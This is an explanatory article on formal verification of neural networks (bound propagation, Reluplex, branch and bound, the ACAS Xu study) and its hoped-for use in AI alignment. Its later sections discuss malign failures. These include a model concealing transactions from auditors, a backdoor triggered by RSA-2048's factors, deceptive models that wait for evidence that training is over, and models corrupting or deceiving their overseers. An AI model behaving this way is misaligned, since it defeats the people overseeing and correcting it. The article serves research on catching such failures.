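# Neural network verification and worst-case guarantees in AI alignment

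## What is a guarantee over all inputs?

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a neural network has a stated property on every input in a stated set. Its approach comes from formal methods, the older practice of proving that programs meet their requirements. Researchers usually motivate it with applications in vehicles, avionics and medical diagnosis, where a single error can cause serious harm. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as their designers intend, have a related worry that a capable system might behave well almost all the time and still do irreversible damage on a rare occasion. Around 2018, some of them began to consider verification as one way to rule out such failures.

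### Networks as functions

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers (pixel brightnesses, sensor readings, encoded words) and returns another list of numbers. Bollig (2026) builds this function from layers in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*. Each layer has a table of weights A, a list of offsets b and an activation function g, and it turns an input x into g(Ax + b). The output of one layer becomes the input of the next, and training sets the weights. Ax + b is linear, meaning that it only multiplies inputs by fixed numbers and adds the results. A stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer, so the activation function has to be nonlinear. The usual choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the larger of zero and its input, so ReLU(4) = 4 and ReLU(−4) = 0.

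Bollig gives a small example, a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons in the middle, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output is the first plus the second minus the third. Since the second minus the third always equals x₂, the network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. Two lines of algebra prove this for every pair of real numbers.

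A second network in the same notes has the same shape but less convenient weights:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂)

output = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

It is harder to see what this network computes. Bollig lists its output at three points: 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Each output is close to the larger input, but this pattern does not hold for all inputs. On (−5, −3), where the larger input is −3, all three middle neurons return zero and the output is 0.07. ReLU never returns a negative number and the three output weights are all positive, so the output is at least 0.07 on every possible input. This is a very modest worst-case guarantee, but no number of trials could establish it. It implies that the network does not approximate the larger input when both inputs are well below zero.

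### Average-case performance and the limits of testing

Training normally improves a network's average-case performance, which is its expected score on inputs drawn from some distribution. A worst-case guarantee is an assurance that the network does not fail in a stated way on any input in a stated set. A network that fails disastrously on one input in a million has almost the same average score as one that never fails. Whether that rare failure matters depends on the stakes. In presenting their paper *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and developers aim for good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where developers must also avoid the worst failures.

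Testing can measure the average. How little it reveals about the worst case is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and that a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester does see n passes and no failures, the largest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

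(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Medical statisticians use this exact form for small trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*. For larger samples, the upper bound is approximately 3/n. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for reviewers of medical trials, recommends this "rule of three" for samples above 30, with the caution that zero observed events do not establish zero risk.

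A thousand clean tests thus still allow a failure rate of 0.3%, and a million clean tests allow three failures per million inputs. At the latter rate, a system that handles a billion requests would fail on roughly 3,000 of them. The bound shrinks as the number of tests grows but never reaches zero.

American roads see about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, and a manufacturer of self-driving cars might want to show that its cars do no worse. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a press account of a RAND Corporation study, reports the same figure for the distance the cars would have to drive without a failure. The study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the necessary miles, and that test-driving alone cannot provide enough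 evidence of safety with respect to deaths and injuries.

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger reaches a similar limit with a different argument. He assumes no prior knowledge of the failure rate, treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on seeing no failures in training and computes the chance of at least one failure in deployment. After n trials without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). If the system runs as often in deployment as it did in training, the chance is close to one half. It becomes small only when the trials vastly outnumber the uses, which Hubinger considers a hard condition to satisfy. Most products are used far more after release than before.

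Both calculations also assume that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the inputs in the test. A clean record on dry roads in daylight puts no bound on the failure rate on ice at night. Hubinger similarly argues that rewarding good behaviour in training guarantees it only on average over the training distribution, and that this guarantee lapses once the distribution shifts. Some shift is unavoidable, if only because a deployed system will encounter dates later than any in its training data. A model whose behaviour depended on the date could pass every test and fail soon afterwards.

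### The verification question

Verification replaces the distribution with a set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem in its standard form. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a property P, decide whether

for every x in X, property P holds of f(x).

Every input in X counts equally toward the guarantee, whether it occurs once a century or every second.

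Together, X and P form the specification, which states precisely which inputs are considered and what the output must satisfy on them. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification on every input in X. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that, in practice, verifiers look for a counterexample, an x in X for which P fails. If one exists, the system does not meet the specification, and a proof that none exists establishes the property.

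Bollig's second network illustrates both outcomes. Let X be all pairs of inputs between 0 and 10. The property "the output is at most 11" is true, because the highest output over X is about 10.85, at the corner (10, 0). The property "the output is within 0.1 of the larger input" is false, and the same corner is a counterexample, because the larger input there is 10. Testing only the three points listed in the notes would have missed this error.

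When a verifier proves a property, it can also produce a certificate, which is evidence that others can check without repeating the search or trusting the verifier. For the claim that the second network's output never falls below 0.07, the certificate could be as short as the statement that the three output weights are positive, but certificates for realistic networks are far longer.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. Many useful tools are sound but incomplete. For example, a crude method could take the highest value each middle neuron of the second network can reach on the square and sum these values, weighted by the output weights. This gives an upper bound of about 20.8. The bound is correct but loose, because h₂ peaks when x₁ is 0 and h₃ peaks when x₁ is 10, so no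 single input maximizes both. The method therefore proves that the output stays below 21, but can only return "unknown" for the true claim that it stays below 11.

For safety, soundness matters more than completeness. An unsound verifier can approve a network that fails, so its approval guarantees no more than a run of passed tests. An incomplete verifier will sometimes fail to confirm a correct network, which wastes effort and may delay a good system. Completeness also requires more computing time, and how much more depends on the verifier's algorithm.

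A proof that a network satisfies property P for every input in X does not show how the network behaves outside X, nor does it rule out faults that P does not describe.

### The standard example: local robustness

Writing down a useful P is often difficult. Bollig gives the example of an image classifier for animals, which is presumably correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats. Verifying this would require a mathematical definition of which grids of pixels depict a dog, and anyone who could write that definition would have little need for the network.

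Local robustness, the field's most studied property, avoids this difficulty. It requires that a classifier's answer stay the same for all small numerical changes to one given input. For an image x₀ that the network correctly assigns to class c, and a small number ε, the set X contains every x within distance ε of x₀, and P requires that the network assign class c to x. Under the most common measure of distance, each pixel may change by at most ε, independently of the others. In one experiment on networks that read handwritten digits, Vorobyov and Ilyushin set ε to 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change that a person would barely notice.

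Even a set this small is much too large to test exhaustively. The standard handwritten-digit image has 784 pixels. If each pixel could take only two values, its original value and a slightly brighter one, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ variants, a number with more than 230 digits. A local robustness proof covers all of these and the infinitely many values in between.

The property requires no definition of a dog or a digit, only one image with a known label and the assumption that tiny changes should not alter that label. Because it is defined around a single image, it covers only inputs very close to that image. A proof for one photograph of a dog proves nothing about another photograph, even one of the same dog from behind. Other properties can also be treated formally. Bollig mentions fairness, in the sense that a network deciding on loans should ignore sensitive attributes, and requirements on how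 a controller behaves over time, such as that a quantity that reaches a critical threshold must soon fall back below it.

### Acceptability

More than any of these properties, alignment researchers want to guarantee general conduct, such as that a system does not deceive the people in charge of it or resist correction. Excellent performance on every input is unattainable, since any system will sometimes meet a question it cannot answer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a weaker target called acceptability, a minimum standard of behaviour that a model should meet on every input.

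Christiano, as quoted by Hubinger, set two conditions that any suitable notion of acceptability should satisfy, rather than listing what counts as acceptable. The first is that a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average is good enough. The second is that requiring a model always to behave acceptably does not make a hard problem much harder.

A standard that meets one of these conditions can easily fail the other. "Give the best possible answer every time" would meet the first but fail the second. "Never produce more than a thousand words" would meet the second, but a model could satisfy it and still do great harm. A suitable standard has to fall between these two, and the conditions alone do not show that one exists. Hubinger counts an honest mistake as acceptable, as well as a failure to do anything interesting. He names non-deception and corrigibility (roughly,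 a willingness to accept correction) among the things one might want the standard to include.

Under the proposal, ordinary training and testing cover the average reward, for which statistical evidence is adequate, and only the minimum standard needs a worst-case guarantee. In the notation above, P becomes "the model's behaviour on x is acceptable" and X becomes every situation the model might encounter.

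Christiano considered three techniques for securing such a guarantee. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails, and developers train the model on those inputs. Ziegler and colleagues later tried this on a language model task. Transparency, or interpretability, means examining a model's internals to understand what it computes, in the hope of recognising the conditions under which it would fail before they arise. Verification aims to prove that no input in X leads to unacceptable behaviour, which requires a precise definition of "unacceptable" and an algorithm that can handle the size of the network.

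## How does a verifier prove something about a network?

A network with two neurons is enough to show how the main verification algorithms work. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Below, neuron A is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and neuron B is ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The verifier must prove that f never exceeds 2.5. This is true because the maximum of f is 2, reached for example at (1, 0). A person can work this out by hand, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works for networks with thousands of neurons.

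Without the ReLUs, f would be (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. A linear function over a box is easy to maximize because each input can be set to whichever end of its range raises the output. The ReLUs make this harder, but each has only two modes. An active ReLU has a positive input and passes it on unchanged, while an inactive one has a negative input and returns zero. If every neuron's mode is known, the network is linear again. Verification algorithms differ mainly in how they treat neurons that could be in either mode.

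### Exact solving

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) treats verification as a search for a counterexample. In the example, that would be a pair of inputs at which f is at least 2.5.

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with every variable at zero, which may put some outside their permitted ranges. It then repairs one violation at a time until none are left, or until it reaches one that no permitted change can repair. A ReLU is not linear, so simplex cannot express it. Katz and colleagues therefore gave each neuron two variables, one for the ReLU's input and one for its output, and temporarily allowed the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable.

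A simplified run on the example goes as follows:

1. All values start at zero, so f is too low. Neither neuron can output more than 2, so the algorithm sets A's output to 2 and B's output to 0.5, which gives f = 2.5.
2. A's input has to match its output of 2, which forces x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.
3. B's input, x₁ − x₂, is now 0, which does not match its output of 0.5. Lowering x₂ to 0.5 repairs B.
4. A's input has now dropped to 1.5, which no longer matches its output of 2.

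Every repair to one neuron breaks the other. After a set number of repairs to the same neuron (five in Katz and colleagues' experiments), the algorithm splits the problem into two parts, one with A active and one with A inactive. If A is inactive, f equals B's output, which cannot exceed 2, so this part contains no counterexample. If A is active, the repairs still cycle, so the algorithm splits on B as well. With both neurons active, f = 2x₁, and with only A active, f = x₁ + x₂. Neither can exceed 2, so no counterexample exists and the property holds.

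Katz and colleagues proved that the procedure is sound and complete. It always finishes, because at worst it splits on every neuron and leaves only ordinary simplex problems. Splitting late saves much work because many neurons never need to be split. They also tested several solvers on eight simple queries about networks with 300 neurons, with a limit of four hours per query. Two general-purpose solvers solved none, and two others solved two each. The commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three quickly but ran out of time whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them.

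The program fell slightly short of the theory, however, because it used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. It monitored the accumulated error and restored its equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

### Interval bounds

Other methods skip the search and compute a range that must contain the output. The simplest is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so A's output lies between 0 and 2, and so does B's. Adding the two ranges puts f between 0 and 4.

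This bound is too loose to prove that f ≤ 2.5. Like the bound of 20.8 on Bollig's second network, it adds maxima that never occur together, because A reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and B only when x₂ = −1.

Propagating intervals takes little more computation than running the network, but the errors compound with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this when they replaced tighter bounds on some inner neurons of digit-reading networks with intervals. The final bounds moved by about 4 to 6 in a network with four layers of 256 neurons, and by at least 750 in one with six such layers.

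### Linear bounds

A tighter method tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. It uses a relaxation, which is an easier problem that allows everything the original does and more, so a proof for the easier problem also covers the original. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced an algorithm of this kind called CROWN, which bounds the output of each undecided neuron between two straight lines.

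Suppose that the input y of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Over this range the graph of the ReLU is flat at zero and then rises. The straight line that joins its two end points is never below it, so

ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

For A and B, l is −2 and u is 2, which gives ReLU(y) ≤ y/2 + 1. Substituting this for both neurons gives

f ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

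Here x₂ cancels, which could not happen with intervals. The bound improves from 4 to 3, but this is still not enough.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, replaces each of these neurons with a line, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the inputs remain. For an upper bound on the output, it uses a neuron's upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a single linear function of the inputs that is never below the network's true output. Each step requires a range for every neuron's input, which the verifier can find by treating the inner neurons as outputs.

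The same scheme works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, given suitable lines. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, whereas Reluplex could take several hours to give an exact answer about a network with 300 neurons.

The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, since all of these stay on or below the ReLU. In the example, a slope of 1 gives f ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2. A slope of ½, which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, gives f ≥ x₁ ≥ −1. A slope of 0 gives f ≥ 0, which is exact. An earlier method required the two lines to be parallel. Zhang and colleagues dropped this requirement and improved on that method's certified bounds by up to 26%.

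*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tunes the slope of every undecided neuron by gradient ascent, the same kind of stepwise improvement that developers use to train networks. This method later became known as α-CROWN. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so stopping early can loosen the bound but never make it wrong.

In the example, better slopes do not improve the upper bound of 3, because it depends only on the upper lines. Even an exact solver for the relaxed problem would return 3. At (1, 0), both neurons have an input of 1 and a true output of 1, but the upper line allows each an output of 1.5. To rule this out, the verifier has to consider the modes separately. Intervals, CROWN and α-CROWN are all sound, but they are incomplete because they stop after computing their bound, even if it doesn't settle the question.

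### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines cheap bounds with case splits. The verifier first bounds the whole problem. If the bound is inconclusive, it picks an undecided neuron, splits the problem according to that neuron's mode, and bounds each part separately. In the example, it might start with A:

- **A inactive.** Now f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This settles the case, although B could still be in either mode.
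- **A active.** Now f ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which can still be as high as 3, so the verifier splits on B.
  - **B active.** f = 2x₁ ≤ 2.
  - **B inactive.** f = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.

These three cases cover every input, and f is at most 2 in each, which proves the property. Reluplex ended with the same cases, but here each one required only a short calculation, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once.

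The verifier can also divide the input box. Halving the range of x₂ lowers the upper bound on f from 3 to about 2.67, because the lines fit the ReLU more closely over a narrower range. Halving it again produces four boxes with bounds of 2.3 or 2.4, which proves the property without deciding the mode of either neuron. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial for control engineers, describes this form of splitting and reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. Dividing the input suits controllers with a handful of inputs. Xu and colleagues found that it does not scale to images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so they split on neurons instead.

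Splitting on neurons restricts the possible inputs in ways that plain CROWN cannot take into account. In the region where A and B are both inactive, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities shows that x₁ cannot be positive, but CROWN still allows it to reach 1. Suppose the network also had a neuron with input x₁ − 0.5, and the verifier was examining the case in which this neuron is active while A and B are inactive. No input satisfies all three conditions, but CROWN would still return a bound. If that bound failed to prove the property, the verifier would have no neuron left to split and no counterexample to report. Xu and colleagues concluded that branch and bound with CROWN alone is incomplete, and they used a slower linear-programming solver to detect such contradictions where necessary.

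Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to do without that solver. Their method adds the assumptions about modes to the bound itself, using adjustable multipliers β. In the region where A and B are both inactive, subtracting a non-negative multiple of either input can only raise the right-hand side, so

x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂).

With both multipliers at ½, the right-hand side is zero, which recovers x₁ ≤ 0. As with the slopes, any permitted values give a valid bound, and gradient ascent finds good ones. If a region contains no inputs, the bound improves without limit as the multipliers grow, so the verifier can discard the region. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these multipliers is sound and complete.

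The new method is also much faster. It was tested on three networks that classify small colour photographs, with 100 robustness properties for each network and a limit of one hour per property. On one of the networks, an older method based on linear programming averaged 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the properties, while the new method averaged 118 seconds and timed out on 3%.

A complete verifier can also be useful if it stops early, because the cases examined so far already give a sound bound. On one network for handwritten digits, linear bounds without splitting proved robustness for 15.8% of 1,000 test images. Branch and bound raised this to 72.7%, taking an average of seven seconds per image. Attacks on the same network showed that the true figure was at most 73.2%, so very few images remained undecided.

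### Why the number of cases can explode

Each undecided neuron has two possible modes, so n undecided neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them when its bounds settle whole groups of cases at once, as happened above when A was inactive, but this isn't guaranteed.

Suppose a larger network consists of ten copies of the example, each with its own two inputs, and adds up their outputs. The highest possible total is 20, and the verifier must prove that the total never exceeds 20.5. Each copy adds 3 to the upper bound until the verifier has split it far enough, and 2 after that. A single copy that hasn't been split far enough raises the bound to at least 21, so the verifier has to fully split all ten copies in every branch. Each copy takes three cases, so the network takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases for only 20 neurons.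 With 50 copies, there would be about 7 × 10²³. A person would notice that the copies are independent and analyze each one once, but the neurons of a real network share inputs and feed into each other, so this shortcut is rarely available.

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known algorithm grows exponentially in the worst case. Typical cases can be much easier. In their experiments, splitting on about 10% of the neurons often fixed the modes of all the others.

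### The ACAS Xu study

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft whether to turn, and how sharply, when another aircraft is nearby. The original design stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory. The prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered these insufficient to rule out faults in the networks.

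Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in altitude (nine values) has its own network. The inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The outputs are scores for five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

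Because the inputs are physical quantities, the researchers could write the specification in feet, radians and feet per second. One property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. The set X contains every situation in which

- the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away,
- it lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- its heading is at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own, which is almost directly opposite, and
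- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

The property P is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict". An engineer can read this specification and judge whether it is right, but Bollig's dog classifier has no equivalent specification.

Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties, some on most of the networks and others on only one. The times below are totals across the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

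| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays under a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
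| Nearby intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
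| Distant intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

In total, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 combinations of property and network, refuted 36 and timed out on 5. The refutations involved two properties and had very different causes. The counterexample for "weak left" revealed a real fault, because the network disagreed with the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

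The 35 refutations in the second row, however, described acceptable behaviour. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so they can rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the intruder is far away. Experts had specified a requirement they did not need, even though the system has only five measurable inputs.

The researchers also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one of the networks. Around one of these, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same for changes of up to 0.01 in each input value, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. A larger region leaves more neurons undecided, so the time a proof takes depends on the size of the input set as well as the size of the network.

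None of these results proves that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested addressing this by combining their method with an existing analysis of the flight dynamics.

### Training networks for verification

The verifiers described so far check networks that are already trained. As Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) noted in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, verification does not indicate how to change the weights of a network that violates its specification. In 2018 several groups began training networks so that verification would succeed, an approach now called certified training.

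Gradient methods can improve the bounds during training because the bounds are functions of the network's weights. For each training image, the procedure computes the ordinary error and an upper bound on the worst violation of the specification within distance ε of the image, then adjusts the weights to reduce a weighted mix of the two. Over time, this produces a network that has learned its task and whose weights give tight bounds.

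The two-neuron example shows how training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. Interval bounds gave f ≤ 4. If training reduced the weight on x₂ from 1 to 0.25 in both neurons, each neuron could output at most 1.25, and intervals alone would prove that f ≤ 2.5. The true maximum would still be 2, but the network would compute a different function. At (0, 1), its output would fall from 1 to 0.25, which would be an error if the task required the original value.

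The methods of 2018 differed mainly in which bound they used. Wong and Kolter used a linear relaxation, which meant solving an optimization problem for every training example. Raghunathan and colleagues used semidefinite programming, a kind of relaxation that takes more computation, and could train only networks with a single hidden layer. Dvijotham and colleagues avoided the repeated optimization by training a second network alongside the first to supply the multipliers for the bound. Using one network to verify another is sound here because every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. If the second network is poorly trained, the bounds are looser but still valid.

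Later that year, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reported better results with intervals, the crudest kind of bound. Intervals are very loose on most networks, but a suitable training schedule produced networks on which they were tight. These classifiers had the best verified accuracy at the time on three standard image datasets. The method also produced the largest model verified with meaningful bounds until then, on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

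This result encouraged optimism about verifying larger networks. If training could adapt a network to a verifier that needs little compute, loose bounds no longer seemed to be a fixed obstacle. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a DeepMind post by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), proposed extending the approach to richer specifications, including safety constraints that would prevent catastrophic failures. It also cautioned that formal verification did not yet scale easily to modern deep learning systems and that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely. The networks certified in 2018 were image classifiers, and their developers had proved that they were locally robust.

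## What was verification expected to add to alignment?

People hoped verification would provide much more than local robustness. Machine learning researchers hoped to treat harmful behaviour as a kind of software bug and prove it absent, and alignment researchers hoped to rule out systems that use their abilities for purposes nobody intended.

### Harmful behaviour as a bug

Kohli and colleagues set out the first of these hopes in DeepMind's March 2019 programme. They defined a bug in a learned system as programmers do, as any behaviour that departs from the specification. By this definition, a network with an excellent test score can still have many bugs. One classifier was more than 99% confident that a photograph showed a three-toed sloth. After changes of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, it was just as confident that the photograph showed a race car.

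The programme combined adversarial testing, training for consistency with a specification, and formal verification. DeepMind researchers had already used adversarial testing on agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes and match human performance on average. Random sampling almost never turned up a maze on which the agents usually failed, but a deliberate search found some. The agents still failed when the researchers made these mazes much simpler by removing many of the walls. In related work, targeted searches took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed.

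When a search finds no failures, the model may be safe or the search may be poor. Many classifiers that seemed robust against weak attacks had an accuracy of essentially 0% against stronger ones. Kohli and colleagues therefore kept formal verification as a separate part of the programme. They hoped to verify safety constraints and other properties, such as consistency with the laws of physics.

### Christiano's argument

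Christiano had given a more urgent reason a year earlier, in February 2018. Developers usually fix software bugs after users report them, which works as long as the damage is limited. Christiano argued that a powerful AI system that fails catastrophically might quickly cause irreversible damage, so developers could not rely on fixing it afterward and would need a worst-case guarantee. He thought the difficulty of getting this guarantee was one of the most likely reasons that "prosaic" alignment, the alignment of systems built with roughly existing methods, might turn out to be impossible. He wrote as an outsider to the techniques he discussed and did not claim to propose anything new.

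His optimism depended on a distinction between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs poorly. In a malign failure, it remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. If an AI system managed a company's payments, paying an unusual invoice twice would be a benign failure. It would be a malign failure if the system moved money through accounts that the auditors never check to meet a target that nobody meant to set.

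Christiano compared benign failures to security vulnerabilities. Such failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, and attackers can exploit them, but they do not systematically push events away from what people value. He considered it neither possible nor necessary to eliminate them in the worst case. Malign failures seemed less likely to him, and perhaps avoidable on every input.

The boundary between the two kinds of failure is sometimes unclear. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will favour strategies that exploit the error. An ordinary mistake then leads the system to pursue the wrong goal competently. Christiano hoped that designing systems to be corrigible instead of optimal would keep the two kinds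 of failure separate, but he called this hope highly speculative.

### Why the plan needed a stronger overseer

Someone or something has to recognise malign failures. Christiano assigned this job to an overseer, the person or system that judges whether a model's output is acceptable. The goal is then to find a model that never produces an output the overseer would judge catastrophically bad.

This goal would be worthless with a weak overseer. If a model writes a long program with a hidden back door, a reviewer who knows less about programming than the model may approve it. Christiano therefore wanted an overseer significantly smarter than the model in training, and hoped to build one by amplification, in which a person consults many copies of a model. To review the program, the person could give each function to a different copy, ask other copies how the functions interact, and combine their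 answers. The group should notice more than the person or any single copy would. Developers could then train a better model under this overseer, build a stronger overseer from copies of the better model, and repeat.

Christiano thought the AI safety community had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because it imagined overseers much less capable than their models. Amplification would make the overseer more capable than the model, but the overseer's advisers are copies of the same kind of model as the one under review, so a misaligned model could corrupt its own oversight. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* treats this as a separate problem and suggests using an earlier version, which developers still trust, to check later ones. That works only if no version becomes able to deceive its predecessor between two checks.

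### What adversarial training misses

Given a capable overseer, the obvious next step is adversarial training, with the overseer deciding which outputs count as catastrophic. Christiano's main objection was that some failures will always escape the search for them. He imagined a case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so the 25th would take just over a year and the 35th more than a thousand years. A thousandfold increase in computing power would uncover only about ten more failures. The world outside training is far more complex than any training procedure and would keep producing new failures.

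An adversary may also be unable to produce an input that it can describe perfectly. Christiano's example, which he called silly, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes, but nobody had published them when *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discussed the example in 2019. Suppose that a model works as follows:

1. Look for two whole numbers greater than 1 in the input.
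2. Multiply them.
3. If the product is RSA-2048, behave badly. Otherwise, behave well.

The example relies on factors being easier to check than to find. Anyone can confirm with pencil and paper that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone given only 8,633 who tries the primes in order will reach 89 on the 24th attempt. For RSA-2048, a computer can still check a proposed answer almost instantly, but trying the primes in order would mean going through primes up to about 300 digits long. Faster methods exist, but the known ones for ordinary computers are still far too slow.

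An adversary could therefore understand all three steps completely and still fail to write down a bad input. Adversarial training would have no example to train on, and the model would pass. If someone later published the factors and they appeared in the model's input, it would behave badly.

Any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy creates the same difficulty. A date is a poor trigger because the adversary can type a future one. A valid digital signature from someone outside the company is better, because the model can check it with a public key but the adversary cannot forge it without the private key. The alignment concern is that a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training because it is in training, might look for this kind of evidence that training is over.

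### What transparency misses

Transparency is attractive because anyone who could read the three steps above would see the danger without factoring anything. Christiano illustrated this with aliens who use human evolution to produce mathematicians. The humans solve every problem they receive, so they appear reliable in behavioural tests. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to be killed otherwise, and would act very differently at the first chance to escape.

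Christiano also argued that inspection might be feasible. Training makes a model intelligent only by improving its performance on the training distribution, so a part that never does anything there cannot become intelligent. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must use machinery that also runs during training, though under different conditions. The factoring check, for example, runs on every training input, even though it always gives the same answer. Inspectors could therefore watch a model run on its training data instead of analysing everything it might do. Christiano warned that this reasoning was subtle and easy to get wrong.

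Inspection is also limited by what the inspector understands. The same three steps could be spread over millions of weights in a form that no one recognises, and deciding whether two circuits compute the same function takes a great deal of computation in general. Even a correct reading can be ambiguous. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that contains a representation of what the overseer would find unacceptable. The model might use this to behave well, or to misbehave only where it predicts that the overseer would not object. In another of the paper's cases, a model is honest now but would become deceptive if it had more time to think, so an inspector could describe its current reasoning accurately and still miss the danger.

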